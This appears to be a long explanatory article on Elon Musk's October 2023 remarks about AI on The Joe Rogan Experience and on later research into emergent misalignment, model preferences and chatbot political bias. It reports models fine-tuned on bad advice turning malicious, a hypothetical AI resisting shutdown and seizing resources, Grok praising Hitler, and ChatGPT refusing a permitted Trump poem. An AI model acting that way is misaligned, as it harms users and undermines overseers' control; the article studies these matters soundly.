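# Elon Musk on The Joe Rogan Experience #2054 (October 2023): what he said about AI

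## The episode and its two passages about AI

In episode #2054 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, released on 31 October 2023, the comedian and fight commentator Joe Rogan talks with Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, for about 2 hours 40 minutes. They discuss AI only briefly, once after talking about people who want humanity to die out and again in the last few minutes, before Musk left to fly to the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (the Bletchley summit), which took place on 1 and 2 November.

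### Musk and AI in October 2023

Musk had been involved in AI for eight years by then. He cofounded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and left after a power struggle with its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the Wall Street Journal. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that OpenAI had turned into a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". In March he signed the pause letter, an open letter that asked developers to halt training for six months on models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.

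In July 2023 Musk announced xAI, a competitor trying to catch up with the leading AI companies he had earlier asked to slow down. Its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023). After the announcement, Musk said his idea of safety was to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. In September he joined other technology executives at a forum on AI that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held in Washington. When he spoke with Rogan, xAI was days away from launching its first chatbot, Grok.

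Some of what Musk told Rogan depends on how a chatbot acquires its opinions. A chatbot like ChatGPT is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right words slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. In the second stage, people write sample answers and compare the model's answers with each other, marking the better one, usually under the company's guidelines. A second network learns to predict these ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The company can also give the finished chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions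 that it receives before the user types anything.

A chatbot can pick up a leaning on, say, Donald Trump from the mix of training text, the raters' tastes or the guidelines, without anyone entering a view directly. This is roughly what Musk meant on the podcast when he spoke of an AI being "implicitly programmed" with values.

### The conversation

This was Musk's fourth appearance on the show, after 2018, 2020 and 2021, and his first since buying Twitter, which he had renamed X. Both men wore Halloween costumes. The Daily Beast described Rogan as wearing a blond wig and a Puerto Rico baseball jersey, and Musk as wearing a silk scarf and long jacket, "half-dressed as the wizard of Australia". They smoked cigars, had a whiskey-colored drink, and later ate pizza.

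Musk had driven to the studio in Austin, Texas, in a Cybertruck, the steel pickup that Tesla was about to start delivering, and the truck took up the first 20 minutes, by the count in Electrek's *Elon Musk reveals a few more details about Tesla Cybertruck*. Rogan shot an arrow at it, which flattened the arrowhead. The two went on to Twitter, Covid, rockets, the chances of making Mars habitable, the fallen cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and a cage fight that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had been threatening each other with for months. ("Zuck pulled out," Musk said.)

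Of these subjects, Twitter matters most for Musk's remarks on AI, because he took his vocabulary from it. He told Rogan that he had bought the company because it was having "a corrosive effect on civilization". He said that a niche philosophy from San Francisco, which he called a "mind virus", had gained a technology that could spread it to the whole world. Elsewhere he says "woke mind virus", his hostile term for a set of left-wing ideas that he thinks spread by suppressing dissent. The Daily Beast noticed that he left out "woke" in this monologue.

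Rogan then compared the virus to "a death cult". Musk agreed, saying, "It's essentially the extinctionists." NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter* (2023), a copy of a CNBC story, identifies the speakers in this exchange. Musk uses "extinctionist" to mean someone who thinks the world would be better without humans. His example was Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whom the New York Times had profiled the year before. Knight proposes that people stop having children.

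### The two passages on AI

Musk's exact words are in the recording, which is on Spotify and, as CryptoRank reported, in full on X. The written versions are less complete. *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk podcast #2054*, which the GitHub user matijagrcic (2023) posted the day after the release, covers parts of both AI passages. Despite its title, it is a transcript of a reaction video in which a finance YouTuber, Meet Kevin, plays the episode, skips parts that seem dull and talks over much of the rest. The text runs all three voices together without labels. It also has mishearings typical of transcription software, such as "Chick-fil-a exports" where The Daily Beast has Musk joking about Hamas and "chickpea exports".

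The Press Association, the British news agency, provides a cleaner text of the AI remarks. Its report, *Elon Musk* (Wright, 2023), which the Independent published on 1 November, attributes each quotation to its speaker. LBC's *Elon Musk* (2023) carries the same copy, so the two count as one source. Comparing Wright's version with the transcript makes it possible to identify the speaker of most of the remarks.

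In the transcript, the first passage begins mid-sentence because Kevin had just fast-forwarded. Musk is describing the summit. He says he leaves in about three hours and mentions the British prime minister. He then asks how AI could go wrong and answers that if extinctionists program it, "its utility function will be the extinction of humanity". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a system that uses one acts to get the highest score.

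Between that question and that answer, the transcript has a long list of possible disasters that comes from Kevin, the YouTuber, though a reader could easily attribute it to Musk. AI might control nuclear weapons, machine guns or tanks, run the power grid or the water supply, set the chemicals in Pepsi, or calculate doses of anaesthesia. In Wright's version, Musk goes straight from the question to the extinctionists within one sentence, and the list fits exactly where Kevin would have stopped the playback to talk. Kevin's list concerns machines with too much control over dangerous equipment, whereas Musk was talking about machines with the wrong values.

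The next comment is that an AI might make decisions "very similar to eugenics". No report identifies the speaker, but the flow of the conversation suggests it was probably Rogan. When Musk replies, he talks about electricity, saying that a square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could power the United States. The two then discuss radiation and Fukushima.

The skipped part probably contained more of the argument. The Star, a Kenyan newspaper, quotes Musk as saying that if you start thinking humans are bad, "the natural conclusion is humans should die out". That line is missing from the transcript and would fit just before the playback resumes.

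The second passage opens with Rogan asking about the pause letter. Musk says that someone else wrote it and that he never expected anybody to pause, but that making a "digital superintelligence" seems like it could be dangerous. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.) Rogan then asks what would happen if the mind virus got control of a superintelligence. Musk immediately calls this "the biggest danger". He says that many AI companies are in or near San Francisco, and that the values he blames for the state of its downtown could enter an AI implicitly.

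Rogan also supplies some of the bleakest speculation here. The line that a sentient AI, able to improve itself, "would find us to be nothing but a problem" is almost certainly his, because Musk's reply that it is a risk comes right after it. A wistful aside about why anyone would bring children into this world, printed in the transcript between two remarks about extinction, sounds like Kevin again. But Musk had already raised the basic idea himself when he linked AI to the extinctionists in the first passage, unprompted as far as one can tell from the cut.

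Musk then turns to ChatGPT, which he calls "pretty woke", and mentions an experiment in which it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Trump. Rogan asks whether people can engineer their way past these dangers. Musk's answer is milder than his earlier remarks. He says the most likely outcome of AI is a good one, but "it's not for sure", and programmers should take care not to make an AI that is "accidentally anti-human".

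Rogan asks one more question, about what the summit should achieve. Musk says he doesn't know, and suggests some kind of regulatory oversight. The transcript nearly ends there, but Wright reports the rest. Musk points out that the law forbids building a nuclear bomb in your back yard, calls AI "maybe more dangerous", and compares it to a genie let out of a bottle.

Chinook Observer adds two things that neither Wright nor the transcript has. It attributes the poem experiment to a March 2023 post by the psychologist Jordan Peterson. In the other two versions Musk credits it only to "people", so the reporter may well have supplied the name. It also includes a few lines in which Musk wonders what happens once humans are no longer "the smartest creatures on Earth". Those could come from a part that Kevin skipped.

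Musk does not discuss Grok, OpenAI's corporate direction or AI trained to lie in either Wright's report or the transcript. This is decent evidence that he did not dwell on these topics in the two passages, but weaker evidence about the whole episode, because the reaction video omits long stretches of it. Only the full recording could rule out a passing remark. His complaint about Microsoft's control of OpenAI dates from the February 2023 Twitter post.

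### When they recorded it

Musk's remark about leaving in three hours shows that he had not yet been to the summit, so nothing he says in the episode draws on what happened there. The episode appears to have been recorded on 31 October. Electrek wrote that day that he was visiting the studio "today", and Rogan wishes him a happy Halloween over the first drink.

The timing makes it hard to believe that the episode was recorded on 31 October, the day it was released. Electrek embedded a post by Rogan on X, apparently the episode itself, and the number in the post's address gives a posting time of 19:00 UTC that day, or 2 p.m. in Austin. The reaction video is consistent with that time, since Kevin remarks on being an hour and nine minutes in shortly after the US stock market closes, at 3 p.m. Austin time. To have the episode online by 2 p.m., Rogan and Musk would have had to start talking by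 about 11 a.m., and Musk would have been on his way to England by mid-afternoon. Yet early in the conversation, when Rogan's bow was not at hand, somebody offered to send for it and said, "We could do the demo tonight." MEAWW, an entertainment site, attributes that line to Musk, but it would make no sense for him to say it if he was going to be over the Atlantic by nightfall.

They must therefore have recorded in the evening, before the day of release. It cannot have been much earlier, because they discuss the boxing match between Tyson Fury and Francis Ngannou "this last weekend", which took place on Saturday 28 October. Monday 30 October fits everything except Electrek's "today", which looks like an assumption that the episode went out live or nearly so. The costumes and the Halloween greeting are consistent with taping a Halloween show the night before. So is Rogan's Instagram post, quoted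 by EssentiallySports, which showed the arrow test already done and announced that the podcast "drops today". None of these outlets gives the recording date, so 30 October is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### What the press picked up

Much of the coverage ignored AI. Electrek, EssentiallySports and MEAWW wrote about the Cybertruck and the arrow Rogan shot at it. The Daily Beast and CNBC covered Twitter and the "mind virus". CryptoRank listed the conversation's topics, including Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not mention AI.

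The outlets that did report the AI remarks did so because of the summit. Wright's story led with the danger of an "anti-human" AI and quoted both passages at length, including the parts about the nuclear bomb and the genie. Chinook Observer presented the risk of an AI with "woke" values as Musk's greatest fear. The Star opened with the warning that AI could wipe out humanity if people in the "environmental movement" programmed it. That wording is looser than the sentence it went on to quote, in which Musk speaks of extinctionists. The Star contrasted Musk with Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, who was also at Bletchley Park and did not want "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" to crowd out more immediate problems.

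Musk's statement that AI will most likely turn out well got less prominence. Wright and Chinook Observer both included it further down in their articles. The Star left it out, which made Musk seem gloomier than he had on Rogan's show.

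## The argument that AI could learn to want human extinction

Musk's remarks about extinctionists form one argument, though he never set it out in order. The argument is that many AI companies are in or near San Francisco, where a common ideology is, at its extreme, against humanity, and that an AI can absorb this ideology without anybody writing it down. It concludes that a superintelligent AI that absorbed it could decide that people should not exist and cause their extinction.

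The ideology Musk had in mind was partly environmental. In the transcript that matijagrcic posted, someone, probably Musk, says that people who take environmentalism to an extreme start to view humanity as "a plague on the surface of the earth". Chinook Observer pointed out that Musk did not say how an AI would carry out an extinction. He also put no percentage on the danger, and since he thought a good outcome most likely, he was warning of a possibility rather than predicting it.

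Since 2025, researchers have tested the idea that a model can learn values that nobody wrote into it. That idea has held up much better than the rest of the argument.

### Values that nobody wrote in

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write computer code with security holes. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

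In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and asked every copy the same 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

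The copies trained on correct answers stayed harmless. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than cartoonish ones. When a user needed money fast, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

To check whether the copies had simply picked up a malicious tone from the sample answers, the OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to train a different model, o3-mini. It wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher when the answer was wrong. It also became misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". The team also examined GPT-4o with a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate patterns, and found one that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misaligned,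 and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. A likely explanation is that the model had already learned from its training text what a villain sounds like, and that practice in giving bad answers made it more likely to write like one.

This supports Musk's phrase "implicitly programmed", since a model can become hostile to people without anyone intending it. But bad advice about cars and medicine brought this hostility out, with no ideology involved. When Wang and colleagues used answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the effect completely.

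Other researchers have reproduced it with mixed success. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion adjustable numbers. Stopping the training early prevented the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the skill being taught. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary chats, and only one of six small models showed a significant effect, with 18 percent of its answers misaligned. But in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 percent of prompts outside those subjects.

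The apparent cure for misalignment may be less simple than it looked. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect turned out to depend on the length of the answers. With lengths evened out, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior. Newer models may be more resistant. The two most recent of the eight in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) were the least susceptible, though the trend across all eight was uneven. Cleaner training text alone does not seem to prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues that compared four mixes of pretraining data. All four models became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that started out best behaved.

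### Whether a model's preferences hang together

Musk spoke of a utility function. An AI with one would have to rank outcomes consistently and act on the ranking, so a chatbot that gives a vicious answer now and then does not yet have such a goal. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for such rankings in 23 language models. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model which outcome it would prefer in many pairs, showing each pair in both orders in case the model tended to pick the first.

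Next they tried to explain the choices with scores. In their statistical model, the score of an outcome x varies from one asking to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the AI picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. When the two averages are equal, the result is 50 percent. When x's average is higher by exactly the amount under the fraction bar, it is Φ(1), about 84 percent. If an AI chose haphazardly or went round in circles, no set of scores would predict its choices well.

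The scores described the models' preferences well, especially for larger models. Circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) fell below 1 percent in the largest ones. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own top-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's. The results closest to Musk's fear were mostly reassuring. Larger models tended to give low scores to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions.

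*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) raises a good objection to the finding about lives. In its tests, GPT-4o compared the same countries on two scales. The inequalities reappeared on a four-point scale, which forced the model to favor one side. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair. This makes a deep-seated bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that the model may deny favoring any country if asked outright, and a habit of giving tactful answers would also produce neutral replies.

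Researchers disagree more broadly about whether such preferences are stable at all. In the moral dilemmas of *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), several models favored tradition over conformity 70 percent of the time and conformity over stimulation 80 percent of the time, yet split evenly between tradition and stimulation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which a model's apparent consistency depended heavily on how the questions were asked, and its stated preferences differed from those its choices revealed. However, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a much larger survey of 106 models, reports a stable core of values in the advanced ones. Large models probably have fairly regular leanings that a change of wording can still upset, which is some way short of the single fixed aim in Musk's scenario.

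### San Francisco and Les Knight

Where developers live may affect their models' values to some extent. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared the moral judgments a range of chatbots made when describing prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The judgments differed between models from different regions of the world, and also among American models. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models grew more alike as the models got larger, and they suspect this is because companies train them on overlapping text. If they are right, a model built in Ohio and trained on the same internet text would end up with many of the same values.

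The step from San Francisco's politics to a wish for human extinction is much longer, and Les Knight is weak evidence for it. The New York Times profile of November 2022, from which Meet Kevin reads aloud in the reaction video, describes his movement as little more than a loose group of people who share his wish to end childbearing. Knight added the word "voluntary" to its name decades ago to make clear that they support neither mass murder nor forced birth control. Musk told Rogan that Knight "literally says" there are eight billion people in the world and it would be better if there were none. That wording is very close to the article's headline, that the earth now has eight billion humans and this man wishes there were none.

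An AI that had absorbed Knight's whole philosophy would try to persuade people not to have babies. In Musk's scenario, the AI pursues human extinction without people's consent. In his defense, an AI might well learn a goal without learning the restriction on how to pursue it. But then the danger would come from the missing restriction, and a great many other goals would carry the same danger.

Musk gave Rogan no evidence that AI developers agree with Knight, beyond saying that the philosophy is "prevalent in San Francisco". Earlier in the transcript, in the part about Twitter, a speaker who is almost certainly Musk describes the region's technologists quite differently, as "moderate, maybe moderate left", and says that the far-left ideology of San Francisco and Berkeley doesn't even reach Palo Alto. Musk also spoke loosely about who is against humanity. He told Rogan that the financier George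 Soros "fundamentally hates humanity", and gave as evidence that Soros had helped elect district attorneys who, in Musk's view, refuse to prosecute crime.

Larry Page, the cofounder of Google, would be a better example of an extinctionist in the AI industry. According to several accounts of private conversations, he dismissed efforts to prevent AI from wiping out humanity as "speciesist" and regarded superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution. If the accounts are accurate, at least one very influential figure has been relaxed about the end of humanity, but because he admired machines, not because of pollution or the state of downtown San Francisco.

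### Harm without hatred

Most researchers who worry about extinction rely on a different argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever an AI's goal is, having more resources will usually help it achieve that goal, and being switched off will stop it from doing so. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore harm people in pursuit of a goal that has nothing to do with them.

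Suppose a company has a superintelligence compute digits of pi, and its utility function is the number of digits it has produced by the end of the year. One data center produces a trillion digits a day. If the company turns the system off after 100 days, the score is 100 trillion. If the system runs all year, the score is 365 trillion, and a second data center would double that. A plan that keeps people from turning the system off therefore scores higher than one that lets them, and a plan that also takes over their land and electricity scores higher still. The function includes nothing about people, and it contains none of what Musk calls the woke mind virus for an engineer to remove.

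Mazeika and colleagues recall an older, domestic version, in which an AI told to make dinner finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat. Musk used a similar example in 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from knowing what it is, so it concludes that it must deliver them dead. Musk drew a lesson about making AI lie, but the story is also an example of an AI deciding to kill people it doesn't hate.

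This argument also has a weak point, because it assumes an AI that pursues one goal relentlessly, and current chatbots only partly fit that description. *Utility Engineering* gives it limited support. Larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. Still, the argument needs far fewer assumptions than Musk's. It doesn't depend on the developers' politics, so it would apply equally to an AI from a company whose values Musk shares.

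### Curiosity as a safeguard

In July 2023, Musk proposed making AI curious as a safeguard, reasoning that a curious AI would find humanity interesting and so would not want to wipe it out. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, replied that models cannot be curious because they are not sentient. That objection is probably too quick, because a program that seeks out whatever it can't yet predict is curious in the sense Musk needs, whether or not it feels anything.

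An AI that found people interesting would not necessarily care about them. Biologists who find mice interesting still dissect them. A curious AI might want to experiment on people, keep a few thousand of them for study, or record everything it could about them and then use the planet for something else.

Patel pressed Musk on this in 2026, saying that humans are curious about the universe but have not tried to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk, who by then no longer expected humans to stay in charge of AI, answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had made protected zones for them instead. Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing one could make out of their atoms. Musk replied that an AI that got rid of humanity would gain only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

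That is a reasonable answer so long as the AI values variety and keeping people around takes few of its resources. Nothing guarantees either, and Musk did not claim otherwise: "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties." In the same interview he said he wasn't sure that AI was the main risk he worried about. His remedy also conflicts with his warning to Rogan. If values can enter an AI without anyone intending them, a company cannot count on the AI being curious just because curiosity is in its mission statement.

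### Is the risk credible at all?

Some critics, including Nick Clegg, thought the whole subject was a distraction. The Star also quoted Aidan Gomez, the founder of the AI company Cohere, who called the "doomsday Terminator scenario" "kind of sci-fi" and wanted more focus on near-term policy. For example, he said AI was not ready to prescribe drugs, where a mistake could kill a patient.

This argument is about priorities, and one can accept much of it without concluding that extinction is impossible. The two sets of problems also overlap. Bad medical advice endangers patients now, and training on it was one of the things that made GPT-4o malicious in OpenAI's experiments, so a developer who checks training data for it is working on both.

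In September 2023, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, called talk of extinction a ploy by some, a real belief for others and "a cynical tactic by even more". Such talk has no doubt been useful to some companies. But the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have generally played the danger down, which would be odd if fear were good marketing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, take the danger seriously and have no AI company to promote.

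Venkatasubramanian also objected that "There's no science in X risk" (existential risk). That claim is harder to defend after the experiments of 2025 and 2026, which measure how unwanted values arise in a model and how consistently it holds them. A fair criticism would be that these experiments measure answers to questions, and that nobody has run one on a superintelligence. By the time anyone can, it may be too late to learn much from the result.

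## Political bias in ChatGPT and Grok, and AI trained to lie

As evidence that ChatGPT is "pretty woke," Musk said it would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. That had been true in early 2023, but by the time he told Rogan, ChatGPT had probably been willing to write about Trump for almost six months.

### The poem about Trump

Twitter users were already sharing the test in January 2023. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that an editor at the company, which rates the political slant of news outlets, saw one of their posts, opened an OpenAI account on 31 January and got the same result. Another user's version, posted a day later, drew 29 million views. Musk replied to it, "It is a serious concern," Semafor reported in *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*. He had therefore known about the test since February, before the March post by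 Jordan Peterson to which Chinook Observer traced his podcast remark.

*Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (Guynn, 2023) quoted ChatGPT's excuse that it did not produce content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature". But ChatGPT's poem about Biden called him "a leader with a heart so true".

A single pair of requests is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. If it refuses half of all requests to praise a president, whoever the president is, one pair in four will come out as yes to Biden and no to Trump without any bias, and those are the pairs that people share. (For a refusal rate p, the chance is p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter.) Repeating the requests helps rule out luck. AllSides and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, both did this and got the same split, Brookings in mid-April for *The politics of AI*. Luck alone would produce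 two such repeats at most one time in sixteen, so the ChatGPT of early 2023 very likely treated the two men differently. When Brookings checked again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem.

The reason for the refusal is less clear. People at OpenAI told Semafor that the company had never made a rule against discussing Trump or trained ChatGPT to avoid him. The people rating its answers may have marked down inflammatory ones, and because online writing about Trump is so often inflammatory, the model may have learned to avoid him too. If so, the refusal is a good example of what Musk calls implicit programming, but it is still weak evidence about ChatGPT's views on tax or abortion.

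Brookings tested those separately by giving ChatGPT political statements and their opposites, and allowing only "Support" or "Not support" as an answer. ChatGPT supported abortion rights, single-payer healthcare, higher taxes on high incomes and a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons, and rejected the opposite of each. But it answered "Not support" both to a statement that a universal basic income is good policy and to one that it is bad policy, so either answer alone would have looked like an opinion. Musk's description of ChatGPT as "pretty woke" was roughly right in 2023, though the poem alone wasn't enough to show it.

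### What later tests found

OpenAI's model still leaned left when the Washington Post tested it in June 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) put more than two dozen political questions to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul marked whether each answer made a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both, and asked every question five more times to check whether the models were consistent.

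The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 argued only the left-leaning side in 80 percent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent. The figure was 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so in 50 percent. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them.

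Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to give context. The 30-word limit may well have hurt Claude, but Gemini presented both sides within it 93 percent of the time. Oddly, that balance also made Gemini the only model to offer an argument in favor when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, found Grok to the right of center. They took eight models through 20 role-plays, on subjects such as police cameras and the minimum wage, with more pressure to take sides at each stage. They had three AI judges rate the answers on ten traits, then combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that the average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Elsewhere the paper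 gives Grok's overall score as −18 and as −23.

However, zero may not be the scale's true center. An answer that Khetan and Khetan wrote to be balanced scored 15.5 with the same judges. Measured from 15.5, Grok was about as far to the right as Llama, the most left-leaning model, was to the left. The scale also counts moral certainty as right-wing and nuance as left-wing. Grok was the most certain of the eight models, so its bluntness would have moved its score to the right even when it was expressing a left-wing view.

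In November 2025, Anthropic published what amounts to a large-scale poem test. It gave several companies' models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics and had AI graders compare the two answers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. A model lost marks if, for example, it wrote full paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66, as Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

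Anthropic also had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The argument over the Trump poem was also about whether a polite refusal counts as even-handed.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), the older models o3 and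 GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models did about 30 percent better. Angrily liberal questions produced more biased answers than angrily conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in a thousand were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that one political answer in ten was biased.

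For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models and collected 180,126 judgments. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions, and that Democrats mostly agreed with Republicans. OpenAI's models had the most perceived slant, four times as much as Google's, and the models from Musk's xAI had the second most.

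### Why company tests and outside tests disagree

OpenAI's models are close to objective by its own measure, but they were the most left-leaning in both the Westwood study and the Washington Post's test. Grok 4 got a nearly perfect score on Anthropic's test, six months after readers ranked xAI's models the second most slanted.

Part of the explanation is that the tests measure different things. Anthropic checks whether a model does equally good work for either side, while the Post asked a question directly and noted which side the answer favored. A chatbot that wrote equally excellent essays for and against the death penalty, but recommended abolishing it when asked, would do very well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's.

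That doesn't fully explain OpenAI's results, because its graders are supposed to penalize a model for giving opinions as its own or covering only one side. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, which seems to do both. OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings. The Post had tested the model directly with its own short system prompt, and ChatGPT's usual instructions might have made the answers more balanced. OpenAI's test also covered earlier models. Still, a company that writes the questions, the marking scheme and the grader can easily make them suit its product, even unintentionally. The outside tests are better evidence of which way a model's short, unprompted answers lean.

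### Grok, Musk's alternative

When xAI announced Grok in November 2023, it promised the chatbot would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and be useful to people of all political views, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Meet Grok*.

Grok leaned left as well. When the researcher David Rozado gave chatbots political quizzes, Grok's "fun mode" scored as a mainstream Democrat and more liberal than the median model, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. In *Grok Grok*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer thought xAI had failed to overcome what the model had absorbed from the internet. Another thought xAI hadn't tried, since it is easy to get a chatbot to play a Republican. In this view, Musk had assumed that rival companies added left-wing opinions on purpose, so xAI only had to skip that step.

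If so, he hadn't taken his own argument seriously. In matijagrcic's transcript, he tells Rogan he doesn't think anyone can program such values in explicitly, only implicitly. If an AI picks up its politics from the internet, one built at xAI will too. Grok may also have inherited some of ChatGPT's politics, since Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

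On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. A few days later, Grok's system prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction and, on 12 July, apologized. It blamed a separate update to the software around the model, which had given Grok some old instructions for 16 hours. These were not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which xAI said had led Grok to echo extremists.

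This is a plausible account of how Grok came to sound like the worst people on X, but it is a weak defense because xAI wrote both the old instructions and the new one.

The changes affected Grok's politics unevenly. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarizes a New York Times test that gave Grok questions from an ideology survey over several months. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

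Grok 4 came out that same week, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Of the seven chatbots in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, only Grok had changed noticeably as the politics of Washington changed. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the software company Promptfoo, placed Grok near neutral but still left of center. It also found Grok the most likely of four models to take extreme positions. An average near the middle can be misleading because a model that is far left on one issue and far right on the next gets the same score as a moderate.

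In the Washington Post's results, Grok gave only the right-leaning side on trans rights, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects that somebody at xAI intervened on that topic. That is a reasonable suspicion, though one topic out of more than two dozen could also be chance.

These results suggest that it is easy to change a chatbot's answer on one subject but hard to give it a consistently different outlook. Asking a chatbot for balance works better. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, readers found them less slanted, and Republicans became somewhat more interested in using them.

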